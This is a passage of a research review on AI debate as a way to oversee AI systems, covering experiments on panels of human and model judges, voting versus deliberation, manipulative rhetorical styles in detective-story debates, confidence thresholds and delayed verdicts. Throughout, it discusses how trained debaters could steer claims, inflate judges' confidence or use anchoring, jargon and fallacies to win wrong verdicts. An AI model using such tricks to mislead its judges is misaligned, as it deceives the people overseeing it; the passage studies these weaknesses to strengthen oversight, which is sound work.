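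*Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that discussion among model judges amplified known biases, such as favouring longer answers or whichever answer comes first. One would expect this if most of the panel leans the same way at the start, because a judge with no strong view then hears several others support the biased verdict and few oppose it.

*Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that a majority vote can systematically lock in wrong answers when language models' errors are highly correlated, a problem they call the "tyranny of the majority". *Minority Sentinel* proposes using what happened during the discussion, as well as the final votes, to decide when to overrule the majority. This might let a lone judge who is right prevail, but debaters in an AI debate could exploit it by learning to produce discussions that look trustworthy.

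### From grading answers to judging debates

The audits show how model judges behave when they read an answer and mark it. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) describes something closer to a trial, in which AI advocates argue over the outputs of language models before an AI judge and an optional jury. One of its two procedures, Multi-Advocate One-Round Evaluation, collects several defences in parallel, so the jurors have arguments to weigh as well as answers.

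D3 is a tool for evaluating models, not for training debaters on a jury's verdicts. It also combines several safeguards, and its parallel defences could improve a verdict even if the jury added nothing, just as hearing two independent consultants accounted for most of debate's advantage in some of the short-story experiments. Measuring the jury's own contribution would require giving the same arguments to one judge and to several, then comparing their accuracy on questions with known answers.

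A correlation between judges' errors measured while they grade answers may be too low or too high for debates. All members of a debate panel read the same speeches, so a skilful misleading argument can lead them to the same mistake, including judges who would have disagreed had they seen only the question. But an opponent who exposes the flaw helps every judge, and on some claims that could raise each judge's chance of being right from below one half to above it. Adding judges would then make a correct majority more likely. Because a few percentage points either side of one half decide whether extra judges help, a good opponent may improve a panel's verdict more than a single judge's.

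Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open how to design such a jury. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, they ask how well jurors' confidence tracks their accuracy, how diverse the jurors should be, whether they should deliberate, and whether people and AI systems should serve together. That study provides initial evidence on all four questions, from people and models who voted or deliberated after reading debates.

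Voudouris and his co-authors also argue that the important measure is a jury's worst-case accuracy on the claims debaters can steer towards. When researchers assign the claims, an experiment measures something closer to average accuracy. The invented panel would score about 90 per cent in such an experiment, and the result would not reveal the claims on which it scores 29 per cent. To find those claims, testers would have to reward debaters for steering, then measure the panel's accuracy on the claims where the debates end up.

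## Voting and discussion among judges: a test with people and language models

Most audits of model panels ask judges to grade answers, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, October 2026) tested panels that judged debates. Some judges were people and others were language models, and the panels either voted or deliberated. People became more accurate after reading debates. Voting in groups of three may have improved their verdicts a little further, but discussion did not. Most of the model panels gained little or nothing from the debates, and forcing them to agree made their verdicts worse.

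### Ten topics and two sets of beliefs

The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each topic, Carro and colleagues wrote a true general belief and a false one, for example that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They also wrote ten pairs of more specific statements. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

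The researchers took the true statements from specialist sources but did not ask experts to check them. At least one of the general beliefs is debatable. They treated it as true that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether it has depends on what counts as an organ. A well-informed judge who doubted the claim would have started the experiment in the mistaken group.

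Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair of statements for three rounds. They wrote at the same time, had at most 100 words per turn and could not concede. The judges had no source text, and the researchers told the human participants not to look anything up.

Each debater also had to argue from the general belief behind its statement. The debater defending the false account of American policy therefore had to deny that a working supersonic airliner existed, while its opponent could cite Concorde. This rule probably made false cases easier to reject. A debater free to choose its own argument could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only what the American government did.

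The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. They report results from 507 people, although the groups in their tables add up to 493. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, which rules out the practice effect that may have helped the judges in the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues.

Participants first chose between the two general beliefs, then between the two specific statements, and rated their confidence in the second choice from 0 to 100. In most groups, they answered the second question again after the debate. The researchers kept the numbers of participants with correct and mistaken general beliefs roughly equal so they could count how often a debate corrected a judge and how often it misled one.

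### Four ways to reach a verdict

A majority vote counts every judge equally, while a confidence-weighted vote adds up the confidence behind each answer. Suppose two judges on the footbridge panel think the bridge is safe, with confidence of 45 and 40, and a third thinks it is unsafe, with confidence of 95. The result is "safe" by majority vote, but "unsafe" by weighted vote, 95 to 85.

Language models tend to report high confidence in almost everything, so the researchers converted the models' figures using a scale that Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) introduced in *ReConcile*, a method for combining the answers of different models. The panel chooses the answer *a* with the largest total

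Σ *f*(*p*ᵢ), summed over the judges *i* who chose *a*.

Here *p*ᵢ is a judge's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and *f* is its weight. The weight is 1 for complete confidence, 0.8 for confidence of at least 0.9 but below 1, 0.5 from 0.8 to 0.9, 0.3 between 0.6 and 0.8, and 0.1 for anything lower. On 100 yes-or-no questions in the original tests, the weighted vote was right 79.0 per cent of the time. A majority vote scored 77.1 per cent, and following the most confident model scored 74.7 per cent.

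In the other two methods, the judges deliberate. In one, they discuss the debate and then each give a final verdict, and the researchers report the share of these verdicts that are correct. In the other, which the researchers tried only with models, the panel must agree on a single answer.

### What voting added for people

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts at each stage.

| Judges | Before the debate | After the debate | After deliberation |
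|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges (92 people) | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| Majority vote (72 panels of three) | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote (same 72 panels) | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |
| People deliberating together (127 people) | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| One person deliberating with two models (105 people) | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

Only the improvements in the first three rows are statistically significant. For comparison, people who heard a single consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

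Carro and colleagues took the individual verdicts that people in all three debate groups gave before any discussion, and sorted 216 of those people into panels of three who had read the same debate. Nobody in the experiment voted as part of a panel, so the panels' gain of 19 points does not measure the value of voting. The result may also depend on which people were grouped together. Regrouping them at random many times would show how much.

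Most of the gain came from the debates changing individual minds. Of those 216 people, 43 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 15 switched the other way, so individual accuracy rose by 13 points. By Condorcet's formula, when judges are right about half the time, each extra point of individual accuracy adds about 1.5 points to the accuracy of a three-judge majority. A 13-point rise would therefore add 19.5 points, almost exactly the improvement in the table.

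Comparing panels with single judges after the debate better shows what voting added. At that stage, 190 of 324 people across the three groups (58.6 per cent) were right. Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority of three such judges would be right 62.8 per cent of the time, and the panels were right 62.5 per cent of the time. Voting therefore seems to have added about four percentage points, but required three times as much judging. With only 72 panels, that difference could be due to chance.

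The case for weighting votes by confidence is even weaker. Weighting raised the number of correct panels from 31 to 33 before the debate and from 45 to 47 after it.

The single judges' improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because they started unusually low. If people guessed both times, their accuracy would move back towards 50 per cent. Across all three groups, debate raised accuracy from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent, a gain of ten points, compared with sixteen for the single judges.

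Guessing does not explain all of that gain. Among the single judges, 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong answer corrected it (35 per cent), while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer gave it up (11 per cent). The people who went on to deliberate together had almost the same rates, 34 and 11 per cent, although they started ten points higher. The third group did worse, with 35 per cent of those who were wrong correcting themselves but 26 per cent of those who were right changing to the wrong answer.

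A panel's verdict also depended heavily on its members' starting beliefs. After the debate, the majority vote was right in 30 of the 36 panels where most members began with the correct general belief. It was right in only 15 of the 36 where most began with the mistaken one, up from 7 before the debate. Someone assembling a panel to judge a question with no known answer could not tell whether most members held the correct belief.

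In a smaller test of whether a debate also corrects related beliefs, another 89 people read a debate on one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which is close to the result for judges who answered the question they had read about, but not reliably better than chance.

### What discussion added for people

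After judging a debate alone, 127 people joined small chat rooms of two to four judges. A researcher coordinated each room, encouraged everyone to take part and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. Only 13 people changed their answers, six to the right one and seven to the wrong one. The discussion raised average confidence from 65.8 to 71.1 but did not improve the verdicts.

With so few changes, the test could have missed a real effect of about five points in either direction. Earlier work gave some reason to expect a benefit from discussion. Carro and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues in which short discussions in small groups made collective judgements more accurate.

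That did not happen here, perhaps because the judges were not experts and had all read the same transcript. They therefore had little to tell each other that the debaters had not already said.

In another test, 105 people each deliberated with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models argued for opposite answers, so each person was in effect reading a second debate with new speakers. The researchers did not tell people who else was in the chat. Three more people were right after the discussion than before it, too few to show a benefit.

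Discussion made the models in these rooms less accurate. Those that the researchers had told to hold the correct belief were right 98.8 per cent of the time after the debate and 88.4 per cent after the discussion. Their stated confidence barely changed, so it would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

### Panels of language models

The models needed a different set-up because they could already answer most of the questions correctly. On its own, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the right statement 85.3 per cent of the time before a debate and 79.0 per cent after it, a fall that could be due to chance. The researchers therefore told each judge on the panels to hold either the true or the false general belief. Each panel had three or seven members, with one more judge assigned to one belief than to the other.

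Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels used five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each judge on these panels also received a random persona that specified traits such as religion, gender and political affiliation. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, majority vote of 3 | 50.5 | 53.8 | – |
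| Same model, majority vote of 7 | 52.5 | 56.3 | – |
| Same model, weighted vote of 3 | 52.5 | 55.3 | – |
| Same model, weighted vote of 7 | 63.1 | 62.1 | – |
| Same model, 3 deliberating | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Same model, 7 deliberating | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| Same model, 3 forced to agree | 50.8 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| Mixed models, 3 deliberating | 59.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Mixed models, 7 deliberating | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

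None of these panels was significantly more accurate after the debate than before it, and panels of seven were not significantly more accurate afterwards than panels of three under any method.

Many of the figures are close to 50 per cent largely because of the design. After the debate, panels of three voted correctly 95.5 per cent of the time if two members held the true belief, and 12.1 per cent if two held the false one. The 12.1 per cent figure was the same before the debate. A shared false belief therefore affected the models' verdicts much more than people's.

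This result may reflect the instructions more than the models' ability to judge. The people had their own beliefs, whereas the models were prompted to answer from an assigned belief and ignore their general knowledge. The prompt also allowed them to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may just have been following the prompt. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions could seem contradictory and may have affected the results.

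The choice of model mattered too. Under the same kind of prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro judging alone improved from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent, and GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 52.3 to 50.8 per cent. The same-model panels used only Claude Sonnet 4, so panels of another model might have gained from the debates.

Three small open models favoured whichever argument came first. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7 and 27.3 per cent. A panel can cancel this kind of position bias by varying the order of the arguments.

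### Confident minorities and forced agreement

The weighted panels of seven scored well even before the debate because a confident minority could outvote the majority. After the debate, weighting the votes raised accuracy from 20.7 to 42.9 per cent in panels where most judges held the false belief, but lowered it from 91.9 to 81.3 per cent where most held the true belief.

Judges who held the true belief were slightly more confident on average, which probably explains why weighting helped overall. The scale magnifies small differences in confidence. A judge with 79 per cent confidence has a weight of 0.3, while one with 81 per cent has 0.5. Three judges at 81 per cent therefore outvote four at 79 per cent, by 1.5 to 1.2. The same rule would help a mistaken minority that was slightly more confident.

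The models' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right. It mostly reflected whether an answer matched the belief the researchers had assigned them. Judges with a false belief were less confident when they gave the right answer than when they gave the wrong one, so weighting votes by confidence would make their correct answers count less than their wrong ones.

Forcing three judges to agree had the worst result. Accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent during the discussion, a statistically significant drop. Nearly all of the drop occurred in panels where two of the three judges held the true belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent.

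However, the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, and the number of correct panels fell by 19, so much of the drop may come from missing verdicts rather than wrong ones. In training, a missing verdict would waste a debate rather than reward the debater with the worse case, as a wrong verdict would.

### Who gives way in a discussion

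Model judges were much more likely to change their minds when they were outnumbered. In same-model panels of three, 25.1 per cent of judges in the minority switched during the discussion, compared with 8.2 per cent of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8 and 5.1 per cent. The next table shows how often minority judges switched, depending on whether they were right.

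| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer (%) | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, 3 judges | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| Same model, 7 judges | 16.5 | 8.6 |
| Mixed models, 3 judges | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Mixed models, 7 judges | 11.1 | 27.8 |

In the same-model panels, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones, although the difference was not statistically significant in panels of three. The correct judges in panels of three had also been slightly more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive when the two sides are otherwise equal, which would be evidence against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also note that judges may have held the assigned false beliefs more firmly than the true ones.

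The contrast between same-model and mixed panels of seven is much stronger and is unlikely to be due to chance. It is consistent with the finding that discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. But those panels had been right 61.3 per cent of the time before the debate, so reading and discussing the debate raised their accuracy by only three percentage points in total.

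Discussion may have helped for reasons other than diversity. The mixed panels differed in both their models and their personas, so the study cannot show which mattered. Their judges also followed the assigned false beliefs less closely, so well over half of their verdicts were right before the discussion. If judges tend to follow the majority, discussion would then spread the right answer more often than the wrong one, even if nobody's arguments improved.

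A vote might have worked just as well, but the researchers did not try voting with mixed panels. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of seven independent judges who are each right 58.3 per cent of the time would be right about 68 per cent of the time. These judges were not independent, so the real figure could be lower. *Minority Sentinel* cites work by Choi and colleagues in which models that discussed a question were no more accurate than models that answered separately, when both groups' answers were combined in the same way.

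Other experiments with mixed groups of models have had conflicting results. In *ReConcile*, three models from different companies discussed questions and then took a weighted vote. On the full set of yes-or-no questions, they were right 78.4 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 per cent for the best of them alone. But Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that discussion between models of different abilities could lower accuracy, even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. Models often abandoned correct answers after reading the others' reasoning.

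Language models can conform to their peers' answers even when the peers give no reasons. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them only the answers of six simulated peers. When three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one, models that had been right switched to a wrong answer 15.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 62.9 per cent when all six peers chose the same wrong answer. When models had been wrong, unanimous correct peers raised the rate at which they corrected themselves from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent.

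The comparison exaggerates how much easier it is to mislead a model than to correct it. The divided peers already leaned towards the right answer, which left less room for unanimous correct peers to help. The questions that models first got wrong were probably also harder. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, followed unanimous peers almost regardless of whether they were right. It gave up a correct answer 95.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 98.2 per cent of the time.

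Allies on a panel help some models more than others. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) varied how many of a model's seven peers were allies who opposed a wrong answer, and measured how often the model went along with that answer. Models with at most 4 billion parameters did so 27.8 per cent of the time with no allies, 25.2 per cent with two and 3.5 per cent with four, a majority of the peers. Models with at least 27 billion parameters did so 7.1 per cent of the time with no allies, and each additional ally lowered that rate. On a panel of small models, one judge who notices a debater's trick may therefore do little to protect the others.

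### Debaters that never learned from the panel

The debaters in the main experiment could not learn from the verdicts, and the researchers chose which statements they debated. Carro and colleagues therefore say that the results do not measure how well a panel would judge the claims a debater could steer the debate towards.

Each voting rule would give a trained debater a different target. Under a majority vote of three judges, it has to persuade two, so a trick that works on only one is not enough. With a confidence-weighted vote, one very sure judge can outweigh two doubtful ones, so the same trick might succeed. If the judges deliberate, a debater could offer a simple misleading argument that a persuaded judge can easily repeat to the others.

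Judges' confidence may be easier to manipulate than their answers. In this experiment, people who were very confident after a debate were right more often than others, which is the best argument for giving their votes more weight. But among people who heard a single consultant, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly, even though the consultant had not been trained on their verdicts.

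## Delayed verdicts and a test of four rhetorical styles

If debaters can make a judge feel sure of a wrong answer, controlling when the judge can decide may help. Under a reading rule, the judge cannot give a verdict until they have read the whole debate. A pause makes the judge wait between reading the debate and deciding. With a confidence threshold, a verdict counts only if the judge is sure enough of it.

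Requiring judges to read the whole debate before giving a verdict guards against decisions based on first impressions. In the footbridge debate, a judge who stopped at the "fastener-integrity ratio" would never learn that the two cracked bolts hold the main span. The rule adds little work for careful judges, who would read everything anyway, but researchers may also have to discard verdicts from people who skim.

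A pause lets the effect of a confident tone fade and gives the judge time to think about the argument. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell roughly define human values as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". A snap verdict on a question of values may therefore also poorly reflect what the judge wants.

A judge who reads a debate in two minutes can give thirty verdicts an hour, but only five if they must then wait ten minutes before each verdict. Judges could read other debates while they wait, but might mix them up. A late verdict is also less useful in training, because the debater may have changed since it wrote the speeches.

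Confidence thresholds keep guesses out of the training data, but more training signal is lost as more verdicts fall below the threshold. Those verdicts probably come from the debates that judges find hardest, where a debater may most need correcting.

### Detective debates with a locked verdict

Liu and colleagues combined a reading rule with four manipulative styles of argument. Their debates are about four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a host leaves a diamond necklace on her bed during a party, and it disappears. One guest, Fiona Duncan, is wearing pointed heels that dent the carpet, and another, Colonel Barrow, is wearing a baggy suit with large pockets. The solution is that Fiona took the necklace.

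Two language models argued over each case, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had blamed. Each side spoke three times, first presenting facts from the story that suited its case, then accusing its suspect, and finally answering the other side. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but not invent new ones. The judges read only the debate, so they depended on the debaters' choice of facts.

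The four styles correspond to weaknesses that psychologists have described in human judgement:

- With anchoring, the debater keeps returning to one fact from its opening and treats everything else as an attempt to outweigh it.
- With fallacies, it relies on a faulty form of reasoning, such as attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim.
- With jargon, it describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms.
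- With verbosity, it argues at greater length and adds a further supporting reason.

For each story, the researchers generated one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, with two versions of each style on each side. They rewrote only the manipulated side's accusation and rebuttal and left the opponent's speeches as they were. This made 68 debates in all.

The judges had to open the speeches in order. Opening a speech started a timer, and the next speech stayed locked until the timer ran out and the judge marked the current one as read. Judges could go back to earlier speeches, but could not give a verdict until they had marked all six as read. They earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the side that accused the real culprit. The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate.

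### How far the styles moved verdicts

| Side using a manipulative style | Judges | Chose the first speaker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8 |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9 |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7 |

Moving the manipulation from the second speaker to the first raised the first speaker's share of verdicts by 17.2 percentage points. This counts the effect twice, once for each side, so Liu and colleagues halve it. On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side using them (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had registered this hypothesis in advance, and an effect this large would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.002).

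The plain debates fit this average less well. First speakers did slightly worse with a manipulative style than without one, while second speakers gained 21 points. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the difference may be due to chance, or these styles may mainly help a side that would otherwise be losing.

The experiment was too small to show which style works best. Between 72 and 76 people judged each style, and a test found no significant difference among the four (p = 0.956). The estimated effects were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, but none was statistically significant on its own. The interval for verbosity, the largest estimate, runs from −0.8 to 22.3 points.

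The longer speeches also contained an extra reason and extra facts from the story, so they differed in more than style. A judge who preferred them may have been responding sensibly to more evidence. Padding that added nothing might have had less effect. A word limit like the one in Google DeepMind's training would restrict both padding and added evidence.

Judges' overall accuracy was about 51 per cent in both plain and manipulated debates, partly because the researchers assigned the styles equally often to the true and false sides. In training, however, a debater could use whichever style won, even when arguing for the false side.

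An accuracy of 51 per cent is hardly better than a coin toss. Style may sway judges more when they cannot tell which case is stronger, so its effect could be smaller in debates where the evidence clearly favours one side. The experiment had no group that judged without a debate, so it is not known whether the debates helped.

### Whether the reading rule helped

All the judges had to open every speech before deciding, so the experiment can't show how much this rule protected them. It does show that the rule was not enough to remove the effect.

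The rule was also lenient. The timers were set for a reading speed of 600 words a minute, much faster than most people read, and totalled 61 to 83 seconds per debate. They stopped people from clicking straight through but did not make them read carefully. Liu and colleagues therefore excluded 29 people who had read at 400 words a minute or more, and another two who could not say what had happened in the story. These exclusions removed nearly 8 per cent of the 400 completed judgements. The remaining judges must have spent at least about 90 seconds on the debate, but none had to wait after the last speech.

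In the plain debates, 51 of the 72 judges chose the first speaker, although a reading rule should at least give the second speaker a fair hearing. Across all the debates, judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second.

This looks like a strong first-speaker advantage, which is how Liu and colleagues interpret it, but they never reversed the speaking order within a story. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier. With only four stories, the two explanations are hard to separate. Running every debate in both orders would distinguish them.

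The researchers also chose debates in which the manipulation had already worked on a model judge. Six language models judged every debate, and a manipulated version passed only if at least one switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. The researchers rewrote the versions that failed. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulation selected because it worked on model judges, and an ordinary speech full of jargon might have less effect.

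This selection is fairly realistic for debate training, since a trained debater would also keep whatever had worked on its judge. The styles moved the six models' recorded verdicts by about 25 points, roughly three times the effect on people, calculated in the same way. The screening guaranteed some effect on the models, so this is not a fair comparison of how gullible each group is. It does suggest that a trick chosen because it works on model judges may be much less effective on people.

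The researchers kept the opponents' speeches unchanged, so opponents could not point out that their arguments had been distorted or explain the other side's jargon in plain words. This kept the comparison controlled, but it removed the protection that debate is supposed to provide. An opponent able to respond might have reduced the 8.6-point effect, though explaining a trick leaves fewer words for the evidence.

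The researchers told the debaters to use these styles, so the experiment does not show whether training would produce them or how strong they would become. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts might find subtler tricks, or combine several in one speech.

### Whether judges noticed the manipulation

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about biased argument. They reported noticing it in 55 per cent of the manipulated debates, but also in 49 per cent of the plain ones. Thirty per cent correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11 per cent the style.

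Judges who identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges. Liu and colleagues suggest that noticing the manipulation may lead people to discount an argument. But the questions came after the verdict, and people may also be quicker to see bias in a side they have just rejected. Judges who identified the manipulated side were no better than the others at finding the culprit.

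Judges who were familiar with a rhetorical style followed it as often as judges who were not. Experience of judging debates did not clearly protect them either. Short warnings about rhetorical tricks may therefore do little, although the experiment did not test training or warnings.

The judges' written explanations are a more promising lead. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for everyone else who gave a reason. Much of the difference came from the necklace story, in which the heel marks were the decisive clue. There, judges who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the rest in 4 of 16. In a story about a missing quarterback, those who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

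Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from the styles. Judges who did so chose the manipulated side 69 per cent of the time, at least as often as other judges. Those choices could still be correct, because the researchers had given the styles to both true and false sides.

### Keeping only confident verdicts

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues analysed verdicts that people had given after reading debates about science and technology, along with their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. They calculated how accurate the remaining verdicts would be after discarding those below a confidence threshold.

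With no threshold, 61.3 per cent of the verdicts were right. This rose to 74.0 per cent with a threshold of 75 and 75.0 per cent with a threshold of 85. The higher threshold kept only 27.6 per cent of the verdicts, or about 60 from roughly 220 people, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 84 per cent. The verdicts it discarded were right about 56 per cent of the time.

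Whether this is worth the lost data depends on how clearly the remaining verdicts favour the truth. Suppose the honest debater gains a point for every correct verdict and loses one for every wrong verdict. If *n* verdicts are each right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its average total divided by the typical size of random variation (the standard deviation) is

√*n* × (2*p* − 1) / (2 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))).

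Without a threshold, 1,000 verdicts at 61.3 per cent accuracy give the honest debater an average of 226 points, with random variation of about 31, a ratio of 7.3. A threshold of 85 leaves only 276 verdicts. At 75 per cent accuracy, these give the honest debater an average of 138 points, with random variation of about 14, a ratio of 9.6. The smaller set therefore gives a clearer signal, unless the confident verdicts are right less than about 70 per cent of the time, which the sample is too small to rule out.

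By this measure, the threshold also compares well with the voting panels in the same experiment. The majority of three verdicts was right 62.5 per cent of the time, while the threshold used about 3.6 verdicts for each one it kept. But the panels decided every debate, and with a single judge per debate the threshold would leave most undecided. UK AISI raises the possibility of instead giving confident verdicts more weight in training, while still using the less confident ones for whatever information they contain.

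The formula covers only random errors. If a style of argument reliably pushes judges towards the wrong answer, collecting more verdicts makes its effect on the result more consistent. A threshold helps only if the misled judges are less sure than the others.

In the detective debates, confident judges do not seem to have been more accurate. Of the 369 judges, 107 gave one of the two highest confidence ratings, and fewer than half of them were right. A confidence threshold at that level would have kept 29 per cent of the verdicts, about the same share as in the analysis by Carro and colleagues, without improving accuracy. Confident judges were also slightly more likely to choose the manipulated side, although the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.048).

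The difference may be because people may already know something about quantum computers or black holes, which would give them good reason to feel confident. Nobody could already know who took an invented necklace, so confidence in the detective debates may have reflected little more than how convincing a speech sounded. The manipulation may also have contributed to the difference. If so, thresholds would be least useful against a debater skilled at making judges feel sure.

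Neither experiment required anyone to wait until they were confident. If judges had to reach a confidence threshold before giving a verdict, those who fell short would have to reread the debate, ask more questions or give up, and some would report a higher number just to finish. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* were closer to this situation, since they chose when to end the debate. Their scoring discouraged false confidence, but they didn't have to reach a minimum level.

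A live threshold would also reward debaters for making judges confident. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who heard a single consultant ended up more confident than single judges who read a debate, but were right less often, so a threshold would probably have accepted more verdicts from the less accurate group.

### Pauses and the sleeper effect

Pauses are the least tested of the three kinds of delay. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues compared immediate verdicts with verdicts after a wait, so their results do not show whether a pause would have helped. UK AISI lists this as an open question.

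The formula above roughly estimates how large a benefit would justify the lost training data. Starting from an accuracy of 61.3 per cent, a pause that halved the number of verdicts would need to raise accuracy to about 66 per cent to give an equally clear signal. A ten-minute wait after a two-minute read would need to raise it to about 75 per cent. A smaller improvement could still be worthwhile if it came from removing a systematic error, which extra verdicts cannot correct.

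Persuasion may weaken with time, as it did in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But those participants had heard only one side. A debate judge hears both a claim and the reasons to distrust it, and may forget one faster than the other.

Psychologists call it the "sleeper effect" when a discredited message becomes more persuasive later. The usual explanation is that people remember the message for longer than the reason to distrust it. In the footbridge debate, A claims that the inspector approved the bridge. Suppose B disproves this with a verified quote. A judge who decides at once will ignore A's claim, but one who decides a few days later may remember hearing about an approval and forget that B disproved it.

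An invented example shows how a pause could make a verdict worse before making it better. Suppose A's claim pushes the judge 10 points towards "safe" and B's correction pushes 10 points back, so they cancel out at first. The claim loses half its force every four days, but the correction loses half every day. After one day, the judge leans 3.4 points towards "safe". The lean peaks at 4.7 points after about two and a half days and is still 2.5 points after eight. If the correction lasted longer than the claim, the same pause would help B.

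This matters particularly for debate, because honest debaters often win by discrediting what their opponents say. If judges forget corrections before the claims they correct, a long pause puts debaters who rely on corrections at a disadvantage. Letting judges reread the transcript just before they decide should reduce this risk, as should showing each correction beside the claim it answers. A pause of a few minutes may cause little forgetting, but it also gives first impressions less time to fade.

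The study by Recchia and colleagues suggests that more thinking time can also strengthen a mistake, if a judge spends it looking for reasons to support a first impression. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges specific tasks before they decide, such as checking the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments. They base this on research with courtroom judges and have not tested it in debates.

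Requiring the same pause in every debate would probably waste time. UK AISI notes that people should ideally decide quickly on both very easy and very hard choices. An easy debate needs no further thought, and on a very hard one the judge may still be guessing after ten minutes. A pause is most likely to help in debates of moderate difficulty, and UK AISI asks whether judges can learn to recognise them. But if judges choose when to pause, those whom a debater has made overconfident will see no need to wait.

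### Testing a delay directly

Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that only experiments could settle uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and biases, and they did not want this research to wait for better AI systems. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *Link OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, they pointed out that AI safety research was often limited to simple tasks such as video games, while problems on the human side might appear only in realistic discussions about values. They announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists, and its debates between people took place later that year.

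Language models can now write the debates, so testing a delay mainly requires judges. Researchers could randomly assign people to decide immediately, after a pause, or after a pause in which they reread the transcript. All three groups would need to see the same debates, including some in which the opponent answers the manipulation. The researchers would have to measure judges' accuracy as well as how much each style sways them, because a pause could make good arguments less persuasive along with bad ones.

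Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose a pause halved the effect that Liu and colleagues found, from 8.6 points to 4.3. Judging by the precision of their estimate, researchers would need roughly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At the rates Liu and colleagues paid, comparing immediate verdicts with one kind of pause would cost about $20,000, excluding any pay for time spent waiting.
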